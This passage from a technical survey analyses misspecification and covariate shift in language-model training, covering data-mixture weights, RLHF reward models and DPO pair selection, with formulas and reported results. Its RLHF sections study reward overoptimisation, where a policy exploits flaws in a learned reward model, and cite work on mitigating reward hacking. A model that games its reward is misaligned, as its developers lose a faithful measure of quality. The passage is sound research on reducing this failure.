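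Holstege and colleagues then retrained the last layer of ResNet50, an image network, on two tasks and the last layer of BERT on one. For each of five existing methods, they compared the standard group weights with weights chosen by their performance on held-out data. The chosen weights improved the measure they were optimising in most of the 15 comparisons, and the improvement was statistically significant at the 5% level in eight. The largest gain was 5.6 percentage points. On one of the larger datasets, the gain was largest when they kept only about a tenth of the data.

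These results show that weights still matter for regularised heads on the features of large pretrained networks. But the experiments compare two sets of weights, not weighted and unweighted training, and much of the gain may come from reducing the noise that standard weights add. The experiments therefore don't measure how much error misspecification causes.

### Data weights in language-model training

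In pretraining, a language model learns from a mixture of domains, such as general text, mathematics and code. It can't reduce its loss to zero on ordinary text, because several different words could often come next, so the argument about perfectly fitted examples doesn't directly apply.

In *Beyond Data Schedule* (October 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, with seven tokens of general knowledge for each token of mathematics. Doubling the weight of the mathematics loss relative to the knowledge loss, with the same data, raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 27.7% to 38.6%. It also raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 31.4% to 32.3%. Still larger weights on mathematics eventually reduced the knowledge score.

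They also developed a method that sets each domain's weight in inverse proportion to the square root of its current loss. When the mixture included code, the method raised average accuracy on five tests by 5.9 points after 120 billion tokens and by 7.8 points after 240 billion. Most of these results come from single training runs.

The weights clearly affected the trained model, and more training didn't remove the effect over this range. But the effect may have causes other than misspecification. Li and colleagues attribute the gains to the learning rate, since a larger weight on a domain makes the model take larger steps to correct errors there. They illustrate this with two noiseless linear regression problems that the same parameters solve exactly. The class is well-specified, but separate weights still improve the results because training stops after a limited number of steps.

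Data order also mattered. A model trained on all its mathematics first and its general text afterwards scored 0.8% on GSM8K, compared with 36.6% when the order was reversed. Both models had the same architecture and saw the same number of tokens from each domain, so their final predictions depended on the order of training as well as on which predictors the architecture could represent.

If unweighted training finds the best member of a model class for a mixture of domains, no other member can have a lower loss on every domain, because its average loss would then be lower too. Xie, Tonin and Cevher (2025) report in *Chameleon* that changing the domain weights during fine-tuning improved a language model's predictions of test text on all the domains, compared with a uniform mixture. The uniformly trained model therefore cannot have been the best in its class for the uniform mixture, and misspecification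 alone cannot explain the improvement. Incomplete training or sampling error must have contributed. The argument suggests the same about Li and colleagues' simultaneous gains in knowledge and mathematics, but doesn't prove it, because those gains are in test accuracy, which is not the loss that training minimises.

The best domain weights also change with the amount of training. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that the ranking of domains by importance in a small experiment reversed with ten times as much data. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), the best number of times to repeat scarce text from a target domain rose steadily with the length of training, reaching about 30 for the smallest sets but staying below 7 for the largest. If misspecification alone determined the best weights,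 they would stop changing as training data became plentiful, so these results suggest that limits on data and training steps still matter at the scales tested.

This evidence does not settle whether misspecification becomes negligible as networks grow. A direct test would keep the source and target distributions fixed and train networks of increasing size, with and without density-ratio weights, until more data and more training steps no longer helped. If misspecification becomes negligible with size, the gap in target loss between the weighted and unweighted networks should shrink towards zero. A gap that appears only in short training runs would suggest that the training procedure causes it, rather than misspecification.

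## Reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) teaches a language model to write responses that people prefer. It usually has three stages. Developers first train a model to imitate example responses. They then sample pairs of responses from this model, ask people which response in each pair is better, and use the answers to fit a reward model that scores responses. Finally, they train the language model to write responses that score highly. This last stage causes a covariate shift because it changes the distribution of responses that the reward model has to score.

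Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons. If $r(x,a)$ is the score of response $a$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,a)-r(x,b))}}.$$

The reward model predicts that a response scoring one point more than its rival has a 73% chance of being chosen. Training minimises log loss on the recorded choices, so it is logistic regression with a neural network supplying the scores. The input is a prompt with two responses, and the output is the person's choice. Source pairs come from the initial language model, and target pairs come from the language model being trained. The relation between input and output stays the same if people judge a given pair the same way whichever model wrote it.

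### Overoptimisation

As training continues, the reward model's scores usually keep rising, while response quality rises at first and then stagnates or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines this problem, overoptimisation, as the stage at which higher learned reward is associated with lower true reward.

Measuring overoptimization takes many judgements, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model. The gold model labels the pairs, a smaller reward model learns from those labels, and the gold model then scores the language model trained against the smaller one. As the language model drifted from the initial model, the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence between them, then declined.

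A straight-line reward model can produce the same pattern. Suppose quality depends only on a response's length $\ell$, with a true reward of $\ell-\ell^2$, so the best length is $1/2$. The reward model can only give scores of the form $b\ell$. The first model's response lengths are distributed symmetrically around an average of 0.2. When rewards differ little, fitting the Bradley–Terry model is nearly the same as least squares, so the best slope $b$ is about $1-2\times0.2=0.6$.

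This slope is right for the first model's responses, since the longer ones are mostly better. Training then lengthens the responses, and the learned score keeps rising after they pass the best length. If their spread is unchanged, the responses are no better than at the start once their average length reaches 0.8. More comparisons of the first model's responses would leave the slope at 0.6. For responses with an average length of 0.5, the best slope is zero, and a reward model with that slope would stop training from lengthening them further.

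### The inconsistency argument

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) make this argument for reward models in general. They interpret overoptimisation as covariate shift under misspecification, and assume that the reward behind people's choices generally lies outside the reward model's class.

Let $L_1(\theta)$ be the expected log loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on pairs from the first model, and $L_i(\theta)$ its loss on pairs from the language model at a later stage $i$. As comparisons accumulate, ordinary training converges to $\theta_1$, which minimises $L_1$. The best reward model for the later responses is $\theta_i$, which minimises $L_i$. By definition,

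$$L_i(\theta_1)\ge L_i(\theta_i).$$

The two sides are equal at the start of training. They generally differ afterwards, though some shifts are harmless. Collecting more comparisons from the first model cannot remove this difference. The language model's updates depend on the scores, so the updates generally converge to the wrong values too. Even with unlimited comparisons and training, the language model may not reach the best policy.

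Importance weighting needs the density ratio for a whole pair. The probability of a labelled pair is the product of the probability of the prompt, the probabilities of the two responses, and the probability of the person's choice. Only the response probabilities change, so the rest cancels:

$$w(x,a,b)=\frac{\pi_i(a\mid x)}{\pi_1(a\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_i(b\mid x)}{\pi_1(b\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_1$ is the first model and $\pi_i$ the current one. Developers don't have to estimate this ratio, because a language model can compute the probability of any response. Reweighting also needs no new responses or labels. The source formally covers the target, since these models give every possible response a positive probability.

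The difficulty is that the weights can be very large. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the excess loss of the weighted reward model shrinks as $W/\sqrt n$ for $n$ comparisons, where $W$ is the greatest weight. If each response has 106 tokens and the current model makes every token 1.1 times as likely, a pair of responses has a weight of about 600 million. Large weights also reduce the effective sample size, $n/E_S[w^2]$. If the model drifts by $K$ nats per response (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), $E_S[w^2]$ is at least $e^{2K}$, so the effective sample size is at most $ne^{-2K}$. The summarisation experiments used 278,496 comparisons, so a drift of about 6.3 nats would leave an effective sample of less than one, and the language models drifted by tens of nats.

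Ackermann and colleagues therefore use an approximation called off-policy corrected reward modelling. They retrain the reward model only once every 100,000 responses, and they flatten the weights almost completely. Standard training penalises drift from the first model by $\beta$ times the KL divergence. After each retraining, their method instead penalises drift from the current model, because they expect the new reward model to be accurate there.

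### Results in two dimensions and in language models

In a two-dimensional example, a response is a point in a square, and the true reward has many peaks. The reward model is a network with four hidden units, and the first policy is a normal distribution around the centre. Standard training improved the true reward at first and then made it worse. Retraining the reward model with full weights after every 200,000 samples made it more accurate near the current policy, and the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds. This is good evidence that the mechanism can occur, but the reward model was deliberately small and the problem had few enough dimensions for full weights to work.

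The language-model experiments covered summaries of Reddit posts and short chatbot requests. The labels came from a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters. The win rate is the share of test prompts on which the gold model scores the trained model's response higher than the reference response in the dataset. Pythia and Qwen 2.5 are families of open-weight models.

| Task and model | First model | Standard training | Two rounds | Three rounds |
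|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Training with two rounds retrains the reward model once, and training with three rounds retrains it twice. The first row averages three runs, and the trained models' win rates had standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points across those runs. Each of the other rows reports a single run.

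The method beat standard training in every comparison, but a further round did not always help. It lowered the small chatbot model's win rate from 25.3% to 24.5%. With Pythia 2.8B, two rounds did slightly worse than direct preference optimisation, which trains without a separate reward model and reached 64.8%. The chatbot models gained 2 to 4 points over standard training, about as much as results varied between runs on the summarisation task. The 28-point gain for Pythia 2.8B partly reflects a weak baseline, since standard training did worse with that model than with the smaller Pythia model.

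In another experiment, GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge. The win rate rose from 57.0% with standard training to 62.9% with two rounds and 70.4% with three. The gains therefore do not depend on one particular gold model, though this experiment still used an AI model in place of people.

### How much the weights contribute

These results don't show that reweighting caused the gains. The researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001 before using them, so even a log-ratio of 100, which corresponds to a weight of about $10^{43}$, becomes a factor of only about 1.1. The main experiments also used a relative ratio that cannot exceed 10, so no pair's final weight could exceed 1.0023. Weights could fall somewhat further below 1 for pairs that are very unlikely under the current model, to about 0.9 at a log-ratio of $-100$.

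In the length example, such weights would barely change the slope. Suppose the lengths are normally distributed with the same spread in both models, and the average has moved from 0.2 to 0.5. Full weights would change the slope from 0.6 to 0. Weights raised to the power 0.001 are equivalent to moving the average from 0.2 to 0.2003, which gives a slope of 0.5994.

An ablation, which tests parts of a method separately, points the same way. On the summaries with Pythia 1B, a single run of each version gave these win rates:

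| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 59.6% |
| Resetting the optimiser and the value estimates | 60.0% |
| Changing only the reference for the drift penalty | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Changing the penalty's reference while keeping the original reward model produced 7.9 of the 9.0 points gained by the full two-round method. The remaining 1.1 points are well within the variation between runs. The difference from the three-round method is 4.2 points, which is more suggestive but comes from only one run of each version.

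Stronger weights did not clearly improve the results. The researchers used a variant of Pythia 1B and two rounds, and tried powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 without the relative ratio. The win rates were 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for standard training. Retraining the reward model more often made the results worse, although in theory it should be corrected after every update. The researchers suspect this happened because the value estimates are inaccurate for a while after each reset.

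Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) later tested the penalty's reference separately in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They kept the reward model fixed and periodically reset the reference to the current model. On the same summarisation task, this raised the win rate of Pythia 1B from 62.2% to 78.1%, more than the full method had achieved in 2025. The win rate rose from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B and from 54.1% to 70.2% for Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Qwen 2.5 1.5B did not improve, going from 82.5% to 82.0%.

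One might expect a reset to work simply by weakening the penalty. For a fixed reward model, the ideal result of penalised training is

$$\pi(a\mid x)\propto\pi_1(a\mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta}.$$

Repeating this $k$ times, starting each time from the previous result, multiplies the exponent by $k$, which is the same as training once with a penalty of $\beta/k$. But in the 2026 experiments, neither a weaker penalty nor one that weakened over time matched the resets. The 2025 paper had compared a weaker penalty only with the full method, which did better.

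The 2026 paper's explanation is that long training after each reset leads to flatter optima, where small changes to the language model barely affect its reward. If the true reward changes smoothly between similar responses, a sharp peak in the learned reward is more likely to be an error. In one run, the researchers used the gold model to label the current language model's responses. The reward model's log loss on these responses spiked after each reset, then fell along with the size of the policy gradient. The reward model had not changed, so the language model must have moved to responses that the reward model judged more accurately. The supporting theory assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, so it applies to text only by analogy.

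The inconsistency argument remains correct, and the two-dimensional example illustrates it, but the language-model experiments provide little evidence that correcting for misspecification caused the improvement. The best remaining evidence for reweighting is that Qwen 2.5 1.5B gained 9 points from the full method in 2025 and nothing from resets alone in 2026. But the two papers used different reinforcement learning algorithms and penalty strengths. A fair control would run the full procedure several times with all weights equal to 1, including retraining the reward model. Replacing one reward model with another might help on its own, because the language model could no longer exploit the quirks of the original.

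### New labels on current responses

Collecting new comparisons moves the source distribution to the target, so training the reward model on them requires no importance weights. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes the coverage of the original comparisons as a limit on what training without new labels can achieve.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four rounds of labelling. They trained a language model with 410 million parameters, using reward models with 70 million and a gold model with 7 billion. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the drift passed about 200 nats, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at high drift. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation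 remained.

Wolf and colleagues found that restarting the language model from the first model in each round was the most reliable approach. When they continued from the latest model, later rounds often failed to repair the damage from earlier overoptimisation. A better reward model may therefore not be enough if the language model has already learned to write poor responses with little variety.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated the language model and the reward model after every 64 comparisons. The language model had 9 billion parameters, and another reward model, based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, simulated the raters. For each prompt, their best method sampled 16 responses and requested a label for the pair on which an ensemble of 100 reward estimates disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched a method that used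 200,000 comparisons of responses from the initial language model.

Fresh labels were only part of this tenfold saving, because choosing informative pairs also helped. Even with fresh labels, performance collapsed after enough updates unless the researchers added a small positive constant to each training signal. The constant affects how the language model learns from the scores but does not change the reward model's input distribution or model class.

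*AERO* (2026) reduces labeling costs by buying labels only for response pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees. The ensemble labels the other pairs. *AERO* trains only the language model on the ensemble's labels, because training the reward models on their own labels could entrench their errors.

Disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble is a good sign of too little data, but misspecified models can agree and still be wrong. In the length example, straight-line reward models trained on plenty of data from the first model would all have slopes near 0.6, so they would all wrongly rank a response of length 0.9 above one of length 0.5. A method that collected labels only where the models disagreed would not collect one for this comparison and would miss the error.

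### Penalties on drift

A penalty on drift keeps the target close to the source. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the error in the language model's average reward by

$$\sqrt{E_S[w^2]}\times\sqrt{\text{mean squared error of the reward model on the source}}.$$

Here $w$ is the density ratio for a prompt with a single response. If the reward model is typically off by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the first factor is 3, the average reward is off by at most 0.3.

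The bound explains why drift is risky but is too loose to use for choosing a penalty. At a drift of $K$ nats, the first factor is at least $e^{K/2}$, which is 148 for 10 nats. An error of 0.1 would then give a bound of at least 14.8 on a quantity that cannot exceed 1. Tang and colleagues also show that clipping extreme log-ratios in the penalty, a common practice, makes the estimate less noisy but adds an error that more samples do not remove.

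The penalty also prevents improvement that requires moving away from the first model. The 2026 experiments by Ackermann and colleagues compared it with a penalty on the size of the policy gradient, which favours flat optima and allows any amount of drift. On chatbot requests, with GPT-4.1 nano as labeller and judge, the Qwen 2.5 models had these win rates:

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
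| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Drift penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Drift penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The drift penalty helped at every size, and the gradient penalty helped more. Resets gave no consistent advantage here, unlike on the summaries. In two further runs at 1.5B with new reward models, the gradient penalty again beat the drift penalty, but resets did slightly better with the most accurate reward model. The researchers warn that a gradient penalty could also lead to a region where the learned reward is flat and wrong. The straight-line reward model is an example, because its slope is the same at every length, leaving no sharp peak to avoid.

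None of these experiments compares fresh labels, drift penalties and gradient penalties under the same conditions. Of the three, only fresh labels let developers find where the reward model is wrong. The penalties need no new labels, but they depend on the reward model being accurate wherever they steer the policy.

### Misspecification or too little data

A reward model can also fail because its training data contain too few responses like those the trained model writes. Suppose the developer in the length example adds a squared term, which makes the class well-specified. If nearly all the first model's responses are short, the estimated curve may still be badly wrong for long ones. More comparisons from the first model would eventually correct the curve but would never correct the straight line. With the amounts of data that developers have, the two failures can look the same.

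Results on model size don't separate the effects of misspecification from those of limited data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that more comparisons and larger reward models both reduce overoptimisation. Wolf and colleagues cite this finding, and their own larger reward models also did better. A larger network can represent more reward functions, which reduces misspecification, but its pretraining may also help it learn more from the same comparisons.

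Wolf and colleagues' comparison of datasets is more informative. If misspecification were the main problem, training on old comparisons could do harm. In the length example, pooling equal numbers of pairs with average lengths of 0.2 and 0.5 gives a slope of 0.3, which would push responses past the best length. In the experiments, pooling the data from all rounds worked best, and clearly better than using only the latest round. A mixture of rounds the same size as a single round did only slightly better than the latest round alone, so most of the advantage of pooling seems to have come from having more data. This evidence is limited because each round restarted from the first model, so the reward model had to score early responses as well as late ones.

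Asghari and colleagues' results also suggest a shortage of data. Their method without fresh labels kept improving as comparisons of the first model's responses increased, and its performance had not reached a permanent limit by 200,000 comparisons. They project that a million comparisons with their best method would be worth a billion without fresh labels. The projection uses fitted curves in which both methods' win rates approach 100% with enough data, so it assumes that misspecification does not limit the method without fresh labels to a lower win rate. If it did, that method might never catch up, however many comparisons it used.

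*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that earlier studies had not established how much drift a given set of comparisons can support. An experiment with a gold reward model could answer this and also measure misspecification. Researchers would save the responses of one overoptimised language model and have the gold model label pairs of them. They would then train one group of reward models on growing numbers of comparisons from the initial language model, and another group, of the same size, on comparisons from the overoptimised model. Both groups would be tested on held-out pairs from the overoptimised model. If the gap in log loss between the groups shrank towards zero as the number of comparisons grew, that would indicate too little data. If the gap levelled off above zero, and longer training did not reduce it, the class of reward models would be the likely cause.

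## Direct preference optimisation and the choice of response pairs

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023 as a way to train a language model on people's choices between responses without a separate reward model. The language model serves as its own reward model, so any limit on the policies it can represent also limits the rewards it can fit. If it cannot fit the true rewards, its errors after training depend on which pairs of responses the dataset compares most often.

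### The implicit reward

Let $\pi_0$ be the base model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty on drift. Rearranging the formula for the ideal policy under penalised training gives the reward as

$$r(x,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them. DPO therefore defines the implicit reward of a policy with parameters $\theta$ as

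$$r_\theta(x,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)},$$

puts it into the Bradley–Terry model, and minimises log loss on the recorded choices. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and training has doubled the probability of one response and halved that of another. Their implicit rewards differ by $0.1\log4=0.14$, which corresponds to a 53% chance that a person prefers the first.

Direct preference optimisation uses the same inputs and outputs as a reward model. If the probability that people prefer one response to the other is fixed for each pair, two datasets that contain the pairs in different proportions differ by a covariate shift.

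The derivation assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response, so its implicit rewards usually cannot match every possible reward function. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO then converges to. Let $n_{x,a,b}$ be the number of comparisons of responses $a$ and $b$ to prompt $x$, $p^*$ the true preference probability and $p_\theta$ the one that the implicit reward predicts. With unlimited data in these proportions, DPO minimises

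$$\sum_{x,a,b}n_{x,a,b}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(x,a,b)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(x,a,b)\big).$$

This is a projection of the true reward, weighted by the comparison counts, onto the rewards that the policy class can express, as least squares projects a curve onto the set of straight lines. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the same result for Bradley–Terry training in general, without assuming that a true reward exists.

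### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues use an example with one prompt and three responses to show how much the counts can matter. The true rewards of the responses are 1, 2 and 0. The base model gives each response a probability of one third, so its expected reward is 1. The policy has a single parameter $a$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^a$, $e^{-a}$ and 1. With $\beta=1$, its implicit rewards are $(a,-a,0)$, up to a shared constant. Matching the true rewards would require $a=1$ for the first response and $a=-2$ for the second, so the class is misspecified.

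Write $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. The policy predicts that people prefer the first response to the second with probability $\sigma(2a)$, the first to the third with probability $\sigma(a)$, and the second to the third with probability $\sigma(-a)$. The true probabilities are $\sigma(-1)=0.269$, $\sigma(1)=0.731$ and $\sigma(2)=0.881$. Setting the derivative of the expected log loss to zero gives

$$2n_{12}\big[\sigma(2a)-0.269\big]+n_{13}\big[\sigma(a)-0.731\big]+n_{23}\big[\sigma(a)-0.119\big]=0.$$

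The factor of 2 appears because $a$ moves the first two rewards in opposite directions. Only the proportions of the counts matter, since the equation uses the true preference probabilities and so leaves out sampling error.

With ten comparisons of each pair, the condition reduces to $\sigma(2a)+\sigma(a)=0.694$, whose solution is $a=-0.43$. The policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.21, 0.48 and 0.31, and its expected reward is 1.17. If the counts are instead 5 for the first and second responses, 5 for the second and third, and 50 for the first and third, the solution is $a=0.40$ and the probabilities become 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32. The best response is now the least likely, and the expected reward is 0.896 (Gopalan and colleagues give 0.895), which is below the base model's.

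| Preference | True probability | Equal counts | Counts of 5, 5 and 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First over second | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| First over third | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Second over third | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Each policy is the best in its class for its own dataset. A negative $a$ puts the second and third responses in the right order, and the first and second, but gets the first and third wrong. A positive $a$ does the reverse. When five sixths of the comparisons are between the first and third responses, getting that pair right is worth two errors elsewhere. The top preference reverses when

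$$n_{13}>2n_{12}+1.65\,n_{23}.$$

If the other two pairs have five comparisons each, 19 comparisons of the first and third responses are enough.

Both datasets cover every pair, so missing data cannot explain the failure. DPO can also fail when coverage is poor. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which many policies reach the same lowest loss, and advises against using DPO with such data. Song and colleagues proposed a coverage condition for DPO that limits how many times more likely a response can be under any policy than under the base model. In the three-response example this ratio never exceeds 3, but DPO still makes the policy worse.

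The density ratio between the two datasets is also modest. Weights of 4, 4 and 0.4 would equalise the counts of 5, 5 and 50 and restore $a=-0.43$. But to choose such weights, a developer has to know which distribution of pairs to aim for.

### Which distribution of pairs to aim for

The purpose of training is to raise the expected reward, and predicting preferences is a means to that end. Suppose the penalty on drift is strong, so that the policy stays close to the base model. Two-stage training with an accurate reward model then finds the policy that minimises

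$$\sum_{x,a}\rho(x)\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\,\big(r^*(x,a)-r_\theta(x,a)\big)^2,$$

where $\rho(x)$ is how common the prompt is and $r^*$ is the true reward. Gopalan and colleagues write the solution as a step along the natural gradient, and their formula is the normal equation of this least-squares problem. Two-stage training is therefore a projection too. Its weights are the base model's response probabilities, and the comparison counts drop out once the reward model is accurate.

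DPO comes close to this solution if the two responses in each pair are sampled independently from the base model and their rewards are similar. Log loss is then nearly squared error in the reward differences, and averaging over such pairs weights each response by $\pi_0(a\mid x)$. In the example the base model is uniform, so sampling from it would give roughly equal counts. DPO's answer, $-0.43$, differs slightly from the least-squares answer, $-0.5$, because the rewards are not very close.

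The lopsided counts would come from a different model that wrote the second response a tenth as often as each of the others. The example is therefore a warning mainly for developers who train on comparisons of other models' responses or select pairs by some other rule.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a method called AuxDPO that removes the dependence on the counts. It adds an auxiliary variable $\delta(x,a)$ to the implicit reward of each response during training and discards these variables afterwards. If the variables were unrestricted, they could fit the preferences by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore requires

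$$\sum_{x,a}\rho(x)\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\,\delta(x,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)=0$$

at the base model's parameters. This means that adding $\delta$ to the rewards would not change how a small step in the parameters affects the expected reward.

In the example, a small increase in $a$ raises the probability of the first response by as much as it lowers that of the second. A bonus paid equally to both therefore gives no reason to change $a$, and the constraint allows variables of the form $(c,c,0)$, apart from a constant. The true rewards are now expressible:

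$$(1,2,0)=(-0.5,\,0.5,\,0)+(1.5,\,1.5,\,0).$$

With unlimited data, training fits all three preferences exactly for any positive counts and returns $a=-0.5$, with an expected reward of 1.20. With the lopsided counts, two other variants of DPO that Gopalan and colleagues tried, IPO and DPOP, gave $a=0.10$ and an expected reward of 0.97.

AuxDPO does not change the policy class, so the policy still ranks the third response above the first, and no value of $a$ can produce the true order. The guarantee also holds only for large $\beta$, where the policy barely moves. At $\beta=1$, the policy in this class with the best balance of reward and drift has $a$ of about $-1.0$ and an expected reward of 1.42. AuxDPO moves the policy only half that far.

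### Benchmark results

Gopalan and colleagues compared the methods on three open-weight language models and two benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions with ten possible answers each, and RewardBench 2 has about 1,870 prompts with preferred and rejected responses. They either trained on 80% of a benchmark and tested on the rest, or trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested on the benchmark. A model was right if it gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model.

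| Model and benchmark | DPO, same benchmark | AuxDPO, same benchmark | DPO, UltraFeedback | AuxDPO, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | 57.1 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench 2 | 56.0 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU-Pro | 39.6 | 45.8 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, RewardBench 2 | 77.2 | 86.4 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, MMLU-Pro | 53.1 | 61.8 | 11.3 | 22.2 |
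| Qwen3 0.6B, RewardBench 2 | 55.1 | 65.3 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons. IPO beat AuxDPO in one, where the 1B model was trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro. When the 8B model wrote out its answers to MMLU-Pro, its accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% after DPO on UltraFeedback and to 39.3% after AuxDPO on the same data. Training on MMLU-Pro gave 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

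These gains are useful, but they don't show that misspecification caused DPO's errors. None of the tests changed how often each pair appeared while keeping the preferences fixed. AuxDPO also gives every training comparison two variables of its own, which could help for other reasons, for example by reducing the effect of mislabelled comparisons on the policy.

The theory also fits full-size models less well than the example. UltraFeedback has about 340,000 comparisons, or 680,000 responses, far fewer than the 8B model's 8 billion trainable parameters. Near the base model, the implicit rewards are approximately linear in those parameters, so unless the gradients for different responses are linearly dependent, some setting of the parameters can give the 680,000 responses any rewards. The class would then not be misspecified on the training pairs, and only auxiliary variables equal to zero would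 satisfy the constraint exactly. In practice, Gopalan and colleagues enforce the constraint approximately, one batch at a time, and add a term that keeps the variables from going to zero. A single pass through the data still leaves the model far from a perfect fit, so the frequency of pairs can matter, but partly because training is limited.

A test with fewer trainable parameters is more informative. Gopalan and colleagues trained only some of the model's layers, only the last layer, or only a small set of parameters added to the last layer. They report that AuxDPO significantly outperformed DPO in the two most restricted settings. Misspecification would produce this pattern, because a policy with fewer adjustable parameters can express fewer rewards.

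### Choosing pairs for real language models

The choice of pairs can matter even when the policy class is correct, because some comparisons are more informative than others. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, study this case. They prove that DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most of order

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(I\,\Sigma^{\dagger})}{n},$$

and that no other method can do better by more than a constant factor on average over the possible true rewards. Here $I$ is the policy's Fisher information, $\Sigma$ measures how well the chosen pairs determine the parameters, and $\Sigma^\dagger$ is its pseudoinverse. This is the same kind of trace as in the results on correctly specified maximum likelihood.

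If the policy in the three-response example could express any rewards and stayed close to uniform, counts of 5, 5 and 50 would by this measure require about 2.3 times as many comparisons as equal counts. With the one-parameter policy, no number of comparisons in those proportions is enough.

In simulations with a correctly specified class, Han and colleagues found that choosing pairs according to the base model's probabilities worked poorly, because the base model rarely produced some of the responses worth comparing. But when the class is misspecified, pairs chosen this way are roughly the ones that give the policy the right weights. Developers therefore face much the same trade-off as with importance weighting, between aiming at the right target and keeping sampling error low.

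Han and colleagues also tested their selection rule on language models. With GPT-2-large and only 175 comparisons of film reviews, it gave higher reward than an arbitrary selection for the same amount of drift. They then trained Pythia 2.8B on about half or 60% of 160,800 comparisons of chatbot responses. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, responses from the model trained on the selected pairs won more often at all three sampling temperatures. The choice of pairs therefore matters at these model and sample sizes. However, the rule aims to reduce sampling error, so its success is not evidence of misspecification.

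Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that improving the preferred responses consistently improved the trained model, while changing the quality of the rejected responses made little difference. Replacing responses changes both which responses the dataset covers and how often each kind appears, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of frequency either.

### Annotators who disagree

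Even a flexible policy can depend on the choice of pairs if annotators have different preferences. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of annotator. One type's rewards for three responses are 6, 1 and 4, and the other's are 3, 9 and 4. Each type's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, but the pooled choices do not. The average rewards are 4.5, 5 and 4, so the second response is best on average.

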